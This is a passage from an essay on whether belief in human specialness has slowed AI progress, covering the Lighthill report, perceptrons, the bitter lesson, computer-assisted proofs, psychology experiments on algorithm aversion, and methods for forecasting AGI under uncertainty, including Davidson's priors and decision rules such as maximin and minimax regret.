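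Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in possibilities that makes it hopeless to solve a 100-variable logic puzzle by trying every answer. If each step of a proof offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. He said programs avoided this only when programmers supplied a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs played as well as a good member of an English county club, and he credited this mostly to the people who wrote their formulas for evaluating positions.

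Lighthill thought people were special. He wrote that problem solving and hand-eye coordination were only a small part of what makes the human race unique, and that intellect achieves little without emotion and relationships. He speculated, while admitting he might be quite wrong, that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. But he then set human uniqueness aside and said it was enough to judge the work "on its own rules and its own aims". His argument about the combinatorial explosion doesn't depend on his views about human uniqueness.

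The report also had less philosophical causes. Throughout his career Lighthill held that the best research was tied to practical problems, and the Council gave him preliminary guidance before he began. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the Council commissioned the survey after hearing that the senior researchers at Edinburgh, one of the two main British centers, were getting along badly. Two of them disagreed about the report. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Donald Michie wrote an impassioned defense of the research and asked for better computers, while Christopher Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill because he valued AI mainly as a tool for understanding the brain.

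Optimists had also made it easier for Lighthill to criticize AI researchers by promising so much. Respected scientists wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared these claims with predictions from the 1950s and saw reason to doubt them.

The report led British academics to lose confidence in AI for about a decade, and the University of Edinburgh reorganized its AI research in 1974. When a government program called Alvey revived the field in 1983, the university's AI department had four academic staff, and soon had fifteen. Yet Howe, who led the department for nearly twenty years, also describes important work from the lean years, including a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's big computing project of the 1980s. Confidence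 fell less in the United States, so researchers there could continue much of the work that British researchers had to give up.

The American computer scientist John McCarthy answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He complained mainly that Lighthill had left out AI's own scientific aim, which is to study how problems can be solved, whether by neurons or transistors. He also corrected a technical point, saying that chess programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, not because they had misjudged the position at the end of one.

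McCarthy, one of AI's founders, also conceded that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He regretted that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions that failed, and he called the field's success only moderate. Since a founder had these criticisms, an outsider could be disappointed in AI without believing in human superiority.

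Lighthill also got an important forecast right. He reported that most people who had studied the matter thought that, before 2000, it was unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. Such systems arrived later, with far more powerful computers. The episode shows that doubt can cost a field its funding, especially when one council controls most of it. But the doubt in this case came mainly from disappointing results.

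### Perceptrons and the rival optimists

Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, were also neglected for a time. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort inputs into two classes, and newspapers reported extravagant hopes for it. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks have severe limits.

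The simplest example is a network that should output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single perceptron multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must output yes when only the first input is on, so a > t, and when only the second is on, so b > t. Therefore a + b > 2t. It must output no when both are off, so t can't be negative, and 2t is at least t. This means a + b > t, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the perceptron wrongly output yes when both inputs are on.

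Minsky and Papert knew that a network with another layer can solve the problem easily, but they guessed that extending their study to such networks would be "sterile". Nobody then had a practical way to train such networks, and a good method became widely known only in 1986. Many people have blamed the book for the delay.

If it did cause one, belief in human specialness was not the reason. Minsky was among the most optimistic people in the field and had predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He preferred to program machines with symbols and rules. Geoffrey Hinton met the same preference as a doctoral student at Edinburgh in the 1970s. He recalls that his supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, had lost faith in neural networks after being impressed by Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, and urged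 him to change topics.

Better attitudes toward neural networks in 1969 might have led to the 1986 training method sooner, but they could not have produced the graphics processors and enormous datasets that made the networks so successful after 2012. How long the neglect delayed today's systems depends on whether ideas or equipment were scarcer, and equipment probably was for most of that period.

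### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a stronger historical case against copying people. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone does much better with a general method, such as search or learning, that improves as computing power grows.

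Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers wanted programs to reason about positions as masters do, and he says they were not good losers when Deep Blue won by searching huge numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge.

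McCarthy himself admired human methods too much. In his reply to Lighthill, he wrote that master-level chess would require more than better search, because a program would have to recognize the patterns that players call "chess ideas". He was confident enough about computer chess to bet £250 on it, a bet he lost in 1978. Twenty years later, a machine that relied heavily on search beat the world champion. McCarthy wasn't a human exceptionalist, because he fully expected machines to master human methods. Most of the researchers Sutton criticizes probably also overrated those methods while expecting machines to master them.

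Researchers who built human knowledge into their programs had a good reason to do so. Lighthill observed in 1972 that programs succeeded only when they contained a great deal of human knowledge. His observation and Sutton's lesson can both be right, though they seem opposed, because general methods need computing power that nobody had then. A researcher who had to get results within a three-year grant would often have been foolish to wait for that computing power.

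Sutton's lesson is also incomplete. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had designed the structure of successful image-recognition networks, so human insight had moved to a different part of the system. Language models contain human knowledge too, though they get it from text rather than from programmers. Sutton is right that designers often stick with human methods for too long. But this supports the claim that trusting human ways of solving problems slows progress, which is narrower than Zeilberger's claim about doubting machines.

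### How mathematicians received computer proofs

Mathematics offers better evidence of prejudice. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them. Haken later recalled that a department head had kept his graduate students away from them. The department head thought that solving the problem by improper means had removed the incentive for a first-rate mathematician to find a decent proof.

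Other reactions were more reasonable, since nobody could check the computer's part by hand and programs have bugs. Reportedly, when Haken's son lectured on the proof, listeners over forty distrusted the computer, while those under forty distrusted the hundreds of pages people had checked by hand. A later reader did find an error in the hand-checked part, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which answered the worry about bugs but didn't satisfy people who wanted to know why four colors are enough.

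Zeilberger has collected evidence about these attitudes, perhaps unintentionally. In 1999 he wrote that computers would soon prove everything mathematicians could, and that mathematicians must change their working habits. The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* rejected the piece, and he posted it online with the reactions he received, as *Responses to Opinion 36* (1999).

An anonymous statistician agreed that mathematicians resisted such views out of obstinacy and biases from their training. Marko Petkovšek also agreed with Zeilberger, but wanted stronger evidence because the methods of the time covered only a tiny part of mathematics. Ira Gessel thought the prediction was false and pointed out that Zeilberger had given no reason for it. Zeilberger called Greg Kuperberg a "Human Chauvinist Pig", although Kuperberg had objected only to the accusations against the journal's editors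 and had said that computers would make all human activity superfluous by the time they made mathematicians obsolete.

Several respondents cared more about explanation than about whether a person or a machine had found a proof. Dror Bar-Natan, who described himself as an avid programmer, counted 29 uses of "proof" and related words in the piece and none of "idea". Michael Larsen was not bothered by the four-color proof, but wrote that he would be bothered if an AI announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too difficult for people to grasp. The complaints of 2026 are therefore not just excuses that mathematicians invented after losing.

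These letters come from a few people who chose to write, so we can't infer from them how common each attitude was. One letter, from Andrej Bauer, is relevant to whether mathematicians should have started teaching computers earlier. He agreed that a large database of mathematics that computers could use would help enormously, but he thought entering theorems into the software of 1999 would be a waste of time because there wasn't yet a good language for it. He expected the tools to arrive in two or three decades.

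Bauer's forecast was good. Lean appeared in 2013, volunteers later built its library Mathlib, and Alpöge and Claude proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib contained. This supports Zeilberger's advice to train computers, but if more people had followed it in 1999, they would have achieved little without better tools. Attitudes might still have mattered indirectly, if more respect for such work had persuaded more people to build those tools.

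Even avoiding computers may have had some benefits. The Quanta article points out that mathematicians developed techniques such as calculus partly to escape long calculations. Mathematics also has prejudices unrelated to machines. In his 2026 opinion, Zeilberger complains that the subject has split into about a hundred fiefdoms with a pecking order, and that many editors reject papers after glancing at the abstract or the author's name. If he is right, papers about computer proofs might have had trouble getting published even if every editor had thought highly of computers.

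### Stricter standards for machines

Unfair standards can also hide what a machine can do. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2025). One is to treat a failure as proof that a system lacks an ability, when something incidental, such as a confusing instruction, may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a successful method as not real competence because people use a different one.

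Researchers compared people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, and the models did badly. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind noticed that only the people had received instructions and practice. When he gave a large model a few examples first, it did better than the people had.

Judgments can also be biased in favor of machines. Fluent writing can persuade readers that a program understands more than it does, and a model may have seen the test questions in training. Careful testers have to guard against both, so correcting anthropocentric bias requires better experiments rather than a more favorable opinion of machines.

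In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson accuses skeptics of moving the goalposts. He says they treated chess as the pinnacle of human thought until Deep Blue won, and then Go until AlphaGo won. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in the comments that this rewrote history, because AlphaGo astonished people and they were not blasé about it afterwards. Aaronson conceded that his description didn't fit every skeptic. Moving the goalposts might not slow research anyway, since it gives developers a new goal.

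### What the psychological experiments measure

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had some participants read about advances in AI and others read about the remarkable abilities of trees. All of them then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human traits, such as having a sense of humor or moral beliefs.

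This looks like the reaction Turing described, but the experiment shows AI progress changing a belief, and Zeilberger's claim requires the reverse effect. The participants also didn't have to deny anything about machines. If anything, someone who decides that humor matters more than logic can more easily admit that machines are good at logic.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether people would choose to rely on a statistical model or on human judgment. In the first of their five studies, 361 people forecast how well business students would do and had to bet on one or the other, with the chance to earn money for accuracy. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's earlier forecasts chose the model, but only about a quarter of those who had seen them did. Many rejected the model even after watching it outperform the human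 forecaster, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

This is a double standard, and it could slow progress if researchers abandoned a promising system after a few silly errors. But people who thought humans inherently superior would have distrusted the model from the beginning, and most people didn't. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters, however, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. If experts in general behave like this, the problem may be worse among researchers than among the public.

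More recent work has studied how people react when they learn that AI was involved. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran sixteen experiments in 2023 and 2024 with more than 27,000 participants, who rated creative writing about 6 percent lower on average when they were told AI had produced it. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll report four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and they did judge other AI users that way.

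A mathematician who expects that reaction might avoid AI or hide her use of it. That prospect evidently didn't stop many from using AI in 2026, when it contributed to every famous solution in Pagel's count. A 6 percent penalty may matter little for a proof that a program can check, but much more when a committee has to decide which of two proposals is more interesting.

All these experiments measure attitudes, or choices that take a few minutes, and most of the participants weren't scientists. The results make it plausible that people sometimes treat machines unfairly, which is a necessary part of Zeilberger's claim. But none of the experiments measures the pace of research, so they don't test the most important part, that belief in human specialness slows progress.

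### How doubters and the study of people have helped

Doubters can speed up research by identifying what machines can't yet do. François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 because he thought high scores on familiar tasks were weak evidence of intelligence. Developers then competed to solve it and its successors. If everyone had been satisfied with those scores, researchers would have had less reason to build such tests.

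The study of human and animal minds has also contributed a great deal to AI. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of the brain, and image-recognition networks were designed using ideas from research on the visual cortex. Even Sutton's field, reinforcement learning, draws heavily on psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards. Someone who thinks the brain is remarkable has a good reason to study it, and what they learn may help people build machines.

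The AI boom is some evidence against Zeilberger's view that belief in human specialness slows progress. Two-fifths of those who answered a survey at the Dartmouth anniversary in 2006 said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, yet rapid progress began just six years later. When research money comes from many sources, a few believers can go ahead even if the majority doubts them, and others copy them once they succeed. Average opinion matters much more when one body controls the budget, as in Britain in 1973.

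A defender of Zeilberger could answer that these few believers prove his point. Aaronson repeats a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that beyond some simple ideas, language models needed only computing power, data and faith that the investment would pay off. Aaronson wondered in 2014 why nobody had trained a neural network on all the text on the internet, but he didn't try it. With more faith, researchers might have built such models a few years earlier. But most of the people who lacked that faith were AI researchers who doubted this particular method, and many of them expected another one to succeed.

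Optimism about machines has drawbacks too. Lighthill wrote that the money spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". That was too harsh, but when enthusiasm fails, people do lose money, and funders then refuse to support the next attempt.

### Special abilities and special worth

People who call humans special mean at least two things: that humans can do something no machine will ever do, or that humans matter in a way machines don't. The Walter Bradley Center, an American organization that defends human exceptionalism, holds both views. It says that humans alone are created in the image of God and that their intellect differs in kind from that of other living things. It expects machines never to have abilities such as creativity, understanding, consciousness and natural language.

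Combining them is risky for someone who cares about human worth. Natural language already looks like a poor choice for the list, judging by what machines can do with it. The Center can reply that machines don't understand what they write. But anyone who bases human worth on abilities will see each new success as a threat, and will have the motive for denial that Turing suspected.

Aaronson proposes that AI built with current methods will, within years, match or beat people at almost any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from, but he still thinks people will remain special because they are frail and mortal. When he had AI write poems or make pictures, he never wanted to frame any of the results, since he could always click refresh and get a thousand others that were just as good. A human artist who chooses one work to show the world gives up others she might have made,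 because her life is short.

Aaronson also offers a speculation from physics. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If your identity depends on your brain at the molecular level, then nobody could copy you the way they can copy a program. This would make each person irreplaceable, but not better at mathematics. Aaronson doesn't claim to know that this is true, and he admits that it wouldn't protect us from an AI that didn't care.

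Someone with this view can work on powerful machines, as Aaronson did at OpenAI when he gave the talk. Deutsch also thinks that people are special and that machines could be too. So Zeilberger's claim that belief in human specialness slows progress is plausible only if the belief is about human ability. Belief in human worth might still lead people to slow AI down, but deliberately, for instance to keep mathematicians employed or to avoid danger. Whether they were right would depend on the value of progress.

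### Evidence that would establish the causal claim

A convincing study would have to show that believing in special human abilities changes researchers' decisions, and that those decisions change how quickly machines improve. Lighthill's report provides some evidence that funding decisions affect progress, but little evidence that this belief caused those decisions. The psychological experiments come closer to testing whether attitudes affect decisions, but they don't examine actual research.

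Journals could test the first part by sending referees the same proofs, randomly labeled as written by a person or a machine, and comparing the recommendations. If referees accept 50 percent of the proofs labeled human, researchers would need about 390 reports in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 40 percent for those labeled machine. First Proof's thirty referees would be far too few, but several journals together could collect enough reports. They would also have to ask the referees beforehand what they think machines can do, because a bias might come from dislike of AI companies, or from a reasonable suspicion that machine-written proofs contain more errors, rather than from belief in human specialness.

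Funding bodies could run a similar test by recording reviewers' expectations before they read any proposals, then assigning reviewers to proposals at random. If reviewers who believe people are special gave lower scores to the same proposals for automated mathematics, the belief would probably be affecting funding. Nobody can run this test on the funding decisions of 1973, but historians could compare what funders wrote in private with the reasons they published.

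It is harder to test whether belief in human specialness slows progress. Researchers could follow mathematicians for several years to see whether those who began with more respect for machines achieved more with them. But people who are good with computers probably already respect them more, so it would be better to choose mathematicians at random for training that might change their minds, and then measure what they and their machines can prove. Even this would measure individual productivity rather than the progress of the whole field.

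Researchers would also have to estimate the size of the delay. Suppose the belief reduces effort on a problem by 30 percent, and progress grows with the square root of effort because people duplicate one another's work. Progress would then be about 16 percent slower, and something that should take twenty years would take about twenty-four. If the field is waiting for faster computers, the same loss of effort might cause almost no delay. If progress depends on one neglected idea, and the only person likely to find it can't get a grant, the delay might be decades.

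## What remaining uncertainty justifies

Before anyone can run all of these studies, mathematicians, funding bodies and companies have to estimate what machines will be able to do, choose what to work on, and decide how fast they want AI to improve. People use "optimism" to mean thinking it very likely that machines will match people at hard problems, working as though they will, or welcoming the prospect. Someone can have one of these attitudes without the others, and uncertainty doesn't support them equally.

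### Probabilities from ignorance

Giving a probability of 50 percent to anything you know nothing about leads to contradictions once there are several statements, though it may seem fair to both sides. Scott Alexander recommends this rule in his blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), using the made-up question "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. Suppose machines might match people by 2050, between 2051 and 2100, or later if at all. Giving each of these 50 percent makes a total of 150 percent. Someone could give each a third instead, but if she then split "later if at all" into "later" and "never", she would have four possibilities with a quarter each. Her probability of success by 2050 would drop from 33 to 25 percent, although she had learned nothing about machines.

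The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a more sophisticated method to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

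Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's method to AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference as a failed trial. With 64 failures by 2020, the method gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

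Davidson doesn't trust this figure because, on the same assumptions, someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 percent. Even the Dartmouth organizers, who hoped for a significant advance in one summer, weren't that optimistic.

He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, p. In the version he favors, if p is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing in every one of the next m years is

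(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). The chance of success within m years is therefore m/(1/p + n + m − 1). The table applies this formula to the next ten years, after seventy years of failure.

| Chance of success in the first year | Years after which success was as likely as not, seen from 1956 | Chance of success in the next ten years | The same chance after tenfold evidence |
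|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 12% | 58% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 6% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3% | 21% |

Every percentage in the third column depends on an assumption about how long AGI would take, not on ignorance alone. Someone who starts with 1/300, for example, assumes that it would probably take about three centuries. Davidson prefers that value and considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. He bases this on comparisons, such as one with eleven ambitious scientific and technological projects whose median completion time was 75 years, and he calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

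The choice of trial matters too. With his preferred starting values, he got a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted each calendar year as a trial, and 15 percent when he counted each fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and he thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1 to 18 percent.

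The calculation should also discourage people from treating past failure as strong evidence that machines will keep failing. Someone who gave success a 1/300 chance in the first year would lower her yearly estimate only to 1/370 after seventy years of failure, because she already expected the work to take centuries.

The rule's biggest weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that it leaves out evidence of how close researchers are to the goal. It counts 2026 as one more failed year, just like 1974. Suppose the 2026 results in mathematics were ten times as likely if machines will reach the goal within ten years as if they won't. Someone who starts at 6 percent has odds of about 1 to 17, and multiplying those odds by ten brings her to 37 percent. The fourth column gives the figures for the other starting points.

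The factor of ten is only an illustration, and optimists and agnostics disagree about how large it should be. It should probably be smaller for AGI than for proving theorems, because AGI also requires success at all the tasks whose results nobody can easily check. But the example shows that an optimist's high probability has to come from what machines have done, since the remaining uncertainty only lowers it.

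### Suspended judgment, middling probabilities and ranges

Agnostics may respond to weak evidence in different ways. Some may suspend judgment, neither believing nor disbelieving that machines will match people at hard problems. Others may assign that outcome a probability near 50 percent, or a range such as 10 to 60 percent.

A single probability can hide how much someone knows. Suppose you have tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair, and know nothing about a second coin, which may be heavily biased. You might give each a 50 percent chance of landing heads. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, you should still give the first coin about a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss, but Laplace's method gives the second 11/12, or about 92 percent. A forecaster who says 50 percent about machines is usually in the position you were in with the second coin, and giving a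 range makes that clearer.

Critics of agnosticism object that people who refuse to give a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a research council declines to fund a project that would cost 20 units and bring benefits worth 100 if it succeeded. If the council wants the best average return, it has in effect judged the chance of success to be below 20 percent, even if it calls itself agnostic.

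The objection is partly right. Declining to decide is often a decision, and the council should at least know what probability would change its mind. But its choice shows only that its estimate was under 20 percent, which could be 1 percent or 19. The council may also be deciding by a method that doesn't need a single probability.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss several such methods in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They think an intelligent decision-maker must avoid two opposite mistakes when listing what might be true. One is "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible foundation. The other, which they call nihilism, is to take so many possibilities seriously that one disregards credible information.

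Agnosticism can turn into nihilism if the range of probabilities is too wide. Suppose an agnostic allows every starting probability between 0 and 100 percent, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if machines will match people as if they won't. That evidence raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 91 percent, but it raises 0.01 percent only to 0.1 percent, and there is always a lower starting point. However much evidence she sees, she will still have to allow every probability. To learn from evidence, she has to exclude some starting points, so she can't avoid judgment either.

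### The case for wide error bars

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) argues for considering a wide range of outcomes. He wrote in March 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models could do most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if they had become only somewhat better and much cheaper. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either.

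His first reason was his own record. Until about 2021 he thought language models were toys with no practical use, and he kept this opinion through several major advances. He was also fairly sure that training a program to predict the next word couldn't produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs.

His second reason was that nobody had found a firm limit. Physics explains why taller towers or balloons can't reach the moon, but the limits people had proposed for language models were assumptions, and models kept exceeding them. He pointed out, however, that fast progress can stop for reasons other than physical limits. NASA's share of the American federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. It then fell by half over the following five years, during which the agency first landed people on the moon, and it never recovered. People in the 1960s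 who extrapolated to cities on Mars were wrong about how much spaceflight taxpayers would fund.

Carlini asked doubters to write down in advance the least impressive achievement that would change their minds. This is good advice because it stops them from dismissing a success after the fact. The last limit on his own list was that language models can't generate new knowledge. He found this hard to state precisely, since most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. Fourteen months later, a language model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which by any ordinary reading exceeded that limit.

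Optimists, like doubters, should name results that would change their minds. Carlini, for example, wrote that he would become much more skeptical of rapid progress if, within a year or two, nobody had shown how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. An optimist who can't name any such result is no better off than a doubter who keeps changing what machines must do to convince him.

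His error bars covered about five years of one technology. Someone can be very unsure about language models in 2030 and still be nearly certain that some machine will eventually match people, as Schneier is. Error bars should also shrink as evidence comes in. It was reasonable to worry about a plateau in March 2025, but results in mathematics over the next twenty months were strong evidence against an early one.

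### Problems that nobody has tested

Wide ranges are still easy to defend for work outside mathematics and programming, and Dominitz and Manski's research on surveys shows why. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4 percent of the people who answered preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of those contacted had answered. If you assume nothing about the others, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Contacting more people wouldn't narrow that range if the same small share replied, because the uncertainty comes from the people who don't answer.

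Testing a machine on some kinds of problem leaves its performance on other kinds uncertain. Suppose a system solves 90 percent of the problems in a test that covers a tenth of the kinds of problem experts work on. Its success rate over all of them could be anywhere from 9 percent, if it fails at everything else, to 99 percent, if it solves everything else. Testing it on another thousand problems of the same kinds would not narrow this range.

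Pollsters usually assume that people who didn't reply resemble those who did. In this example, that would mean a 90 percent success rate on the untested problems too, which hardly anyone believes after the experiments with machine-learning research. Dominitz and Manski prefer weaker, defensible assumptions. If the success rate on the untested problems is 30 to 70 percentage points lower, the overall rate is between 27 and 63 percent. That range is wide but useful, and a few tests on neglected kinds of problems would narrow it far more than further tests in mathematics would.

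They also use missing data as a test of intelligence. They see no sign that AI based on current machine learning will do better than people at finding credible assumptions about such data. As far as they could find, machine-learning researchers fill gaps much as everyone else does, generally by assuming that the missing cases resemble the others.

This is a fair criticism of the published methods, but it is weaker evidence about what a language model could do. Dominitz and Manski report no experiment in which they gave a model such a problem and compared its assumptions with an expert's. A model may have been trained on Manski's work even if its engineers haven't read it. Missing data limits people as much as machines, so a machine could match economists here without solving a problem they can't solve either.

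They "do not dismiss the possibility" that AI will someday develop a better approach to uncertainty, perhaps one that people can't currently imagine, and they say it would be foolhardy to insist otherwise. So they are confident about the current path but agnostic about later ones. This position is coherent and more careful than that of Hut or Bar-Hillel, who took the failure of one method as a reason to doubt them all.

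### The safe uncertainty fallacy and the burden of proof

Some people use uncertainty as reassurance. In an essay that The Free Press republished in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody predicted those of fire or the printing press. He thought the right response to forecasts that AGI will destroy humanity was "radical agnosticism", which treats all specific scenarios as pretty unlikely, and he concluded that we should "take the plunge".

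Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He and Cowen were arguing about danger, but he says people had for years made the same mistake about when AI would arrive, assuming it was far off because nobody knew when it would come. An optimist makes the opposite mistake if she concludes that there is no limit to what machines can do because nobody has found one.

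Alexander found three possible versions of Cowen's argument. The first is that inventions rarely kill everyone, so we should assume that AI won't. But someone could reply that more intelligent human species have usually replaced less intelligent ones, and deciding which comparison is right requires further argument. Forecasts of AI's abilities have the same problem. AGI may belong with ambitious technologies that people eventually built, or with ideas that repeatedly disappointed their supporters.

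In the second version, disaster is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1 percent. Alexander answers with the example of an alien spaceship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or uranium traders, but thinking of additional harmless reasons for their visit doesn't make us safer. Possible outcomes needn't be equally likely, and several unlikely ones can together be likely. If there were twenty mutually exclusive ways for machines to match people, each with a 3 percent chance, the chance that one of them happens would be 60 percent.

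The third version is that we should give no weight to unproven claims. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either.

Cowen's essay contains a better argument than any of these. He thinks the stable world of recent decades will end whatever happens with AI, so the choice is between two uncertain futures, only one of which brings the benefits of more intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on uncertainty making disaster unlikely, but it does assume there are only two choices. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejects both shutting everything down and simply going ahead, and proposes a third option, a crash program of safety research.

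Carlini isn't sure which side has the burden of proof, and he argues it both ways. Anyone who claims we can build a magic box that does everything better than people should have to show it, and "you can't prove that it's impossible" is no answer. But performance has improved steadily as systems grew a millionfold, so perhaps anyone who expects the trend to stop within the next thousandfold increase should have to explain why.

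A burden of proof is a rule about who loses if nobody produces more evidence. Courts put it on the prosecution because they consider convicting the innocent worse than releasing the guilty, not because most defendants are innocent. So the burden depends on what is at stake in a decision. A hospital should demand strong evidence before it lets a machine diagnose patients alone, while a mathematician needs very little before she tries one on a lemma, because she risks only a spare afternoon. These standards don't measure how likely the machine is to succeed. If the only question is what to believe, the claims that machines will match people at hard problems and that they never will both need reasons. The claim that nobody knows also needs reasons when someone has already shown relevant results.

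### Optimism as a working assumption

A researcher can work as though machines will succeed without thinking it likely. Philosophers have long asked whether she may also believe it for the sake of her work.

In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship until he sincerely believes it is safe. Clifford considered the owner guilty if the ship sinks with everyone aboard, and just as guilty if it happens to arrive safely.

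The philosopher William James replied in 1896 that people have two aims, to find truth and to avoid error, and that someone who cares only about avoiding error will miss many truths. He thought people are entitled to let their hopes decide when a choice is important and unavoidable and the evidence can't settle it. He added that some beliefs help make themselves true. For example, if you refuse to trust anyone until they have proved they like you, you will have fewer friends.

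Optimism about machines only partly meets James's conditions. Confidence may keep a researcher working through years of failure, much as trust makes friendship possible. But she can usually try something small before committing, and the evidence will probably settle many of these questions within her lifetime. Her belief also can't make a wrong method work, just as the shipowner's belief couldn't make his ship seaworthy.

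A researcher doesn't need to believe that a project will succeed to work hard on it. She can give it a 20 percent chance and still try. Clifford allowed that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, partly because acting produces the evidence we lack. Even if Zeilberger is right that belief in human superiority slows research, that would be a reason to change how people work, not evidence that machines will surpass them.

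Karl Popper called optimism a duty, because the future is open and people are responsible for what they do with it. Deutsch, who admires Popper, holds that if the laws of nature don't forbid something, people can achieve it once they have the right knowledge. He means that we should treat a failure as a problem to solve, not as a sign that we have reached a limit. He isn't predicting success, since people may fail to find the knowledge.

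This is a sensible attitude to research in general, but it gives little help in choosing what to work on. Alchemists assumed that people could turn other metals into gold. The laws of physics allow it, and physicists have since made tiny amounts, but nobody could have done it with a furnace, however optimistic they were. Deutsch himself thinks that current AI research leads away from AGI, so someone could share his optimism completely and still refuse to spend anything on larger language models.

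Choosing a project requires comparing its cost with what it might achieve. Suppose the research council again has a project that costs 20 and brings 100 if it succeeds, but this time thinks the chance of success, p, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The average gain from trying is 100p − 20, which ranges from a loss of 10 to a gain of 40. The council therefore can't use average gain to decide whether to try unless it can tell whether p is above or below 0.2.

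Dominitz and Manski describe two methods that don't require settling on one value of p. *Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case for trying is a loss of 10, and not trying loses nothing, so under this rule the council shouldn't try. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest.

| Option | Average gain if p = 0.1 | Average gain if p = 0.6 | Largest regret |
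|---|---|---|---|
| Try | −10 | 40 | 10 |
| Don't try | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the council tries and p is 0.1, it does 10 worse than if it had stayed out. If it stays out and p is 0.6, it misses a gain of 40. It should therefore try under the minimax regret rule.

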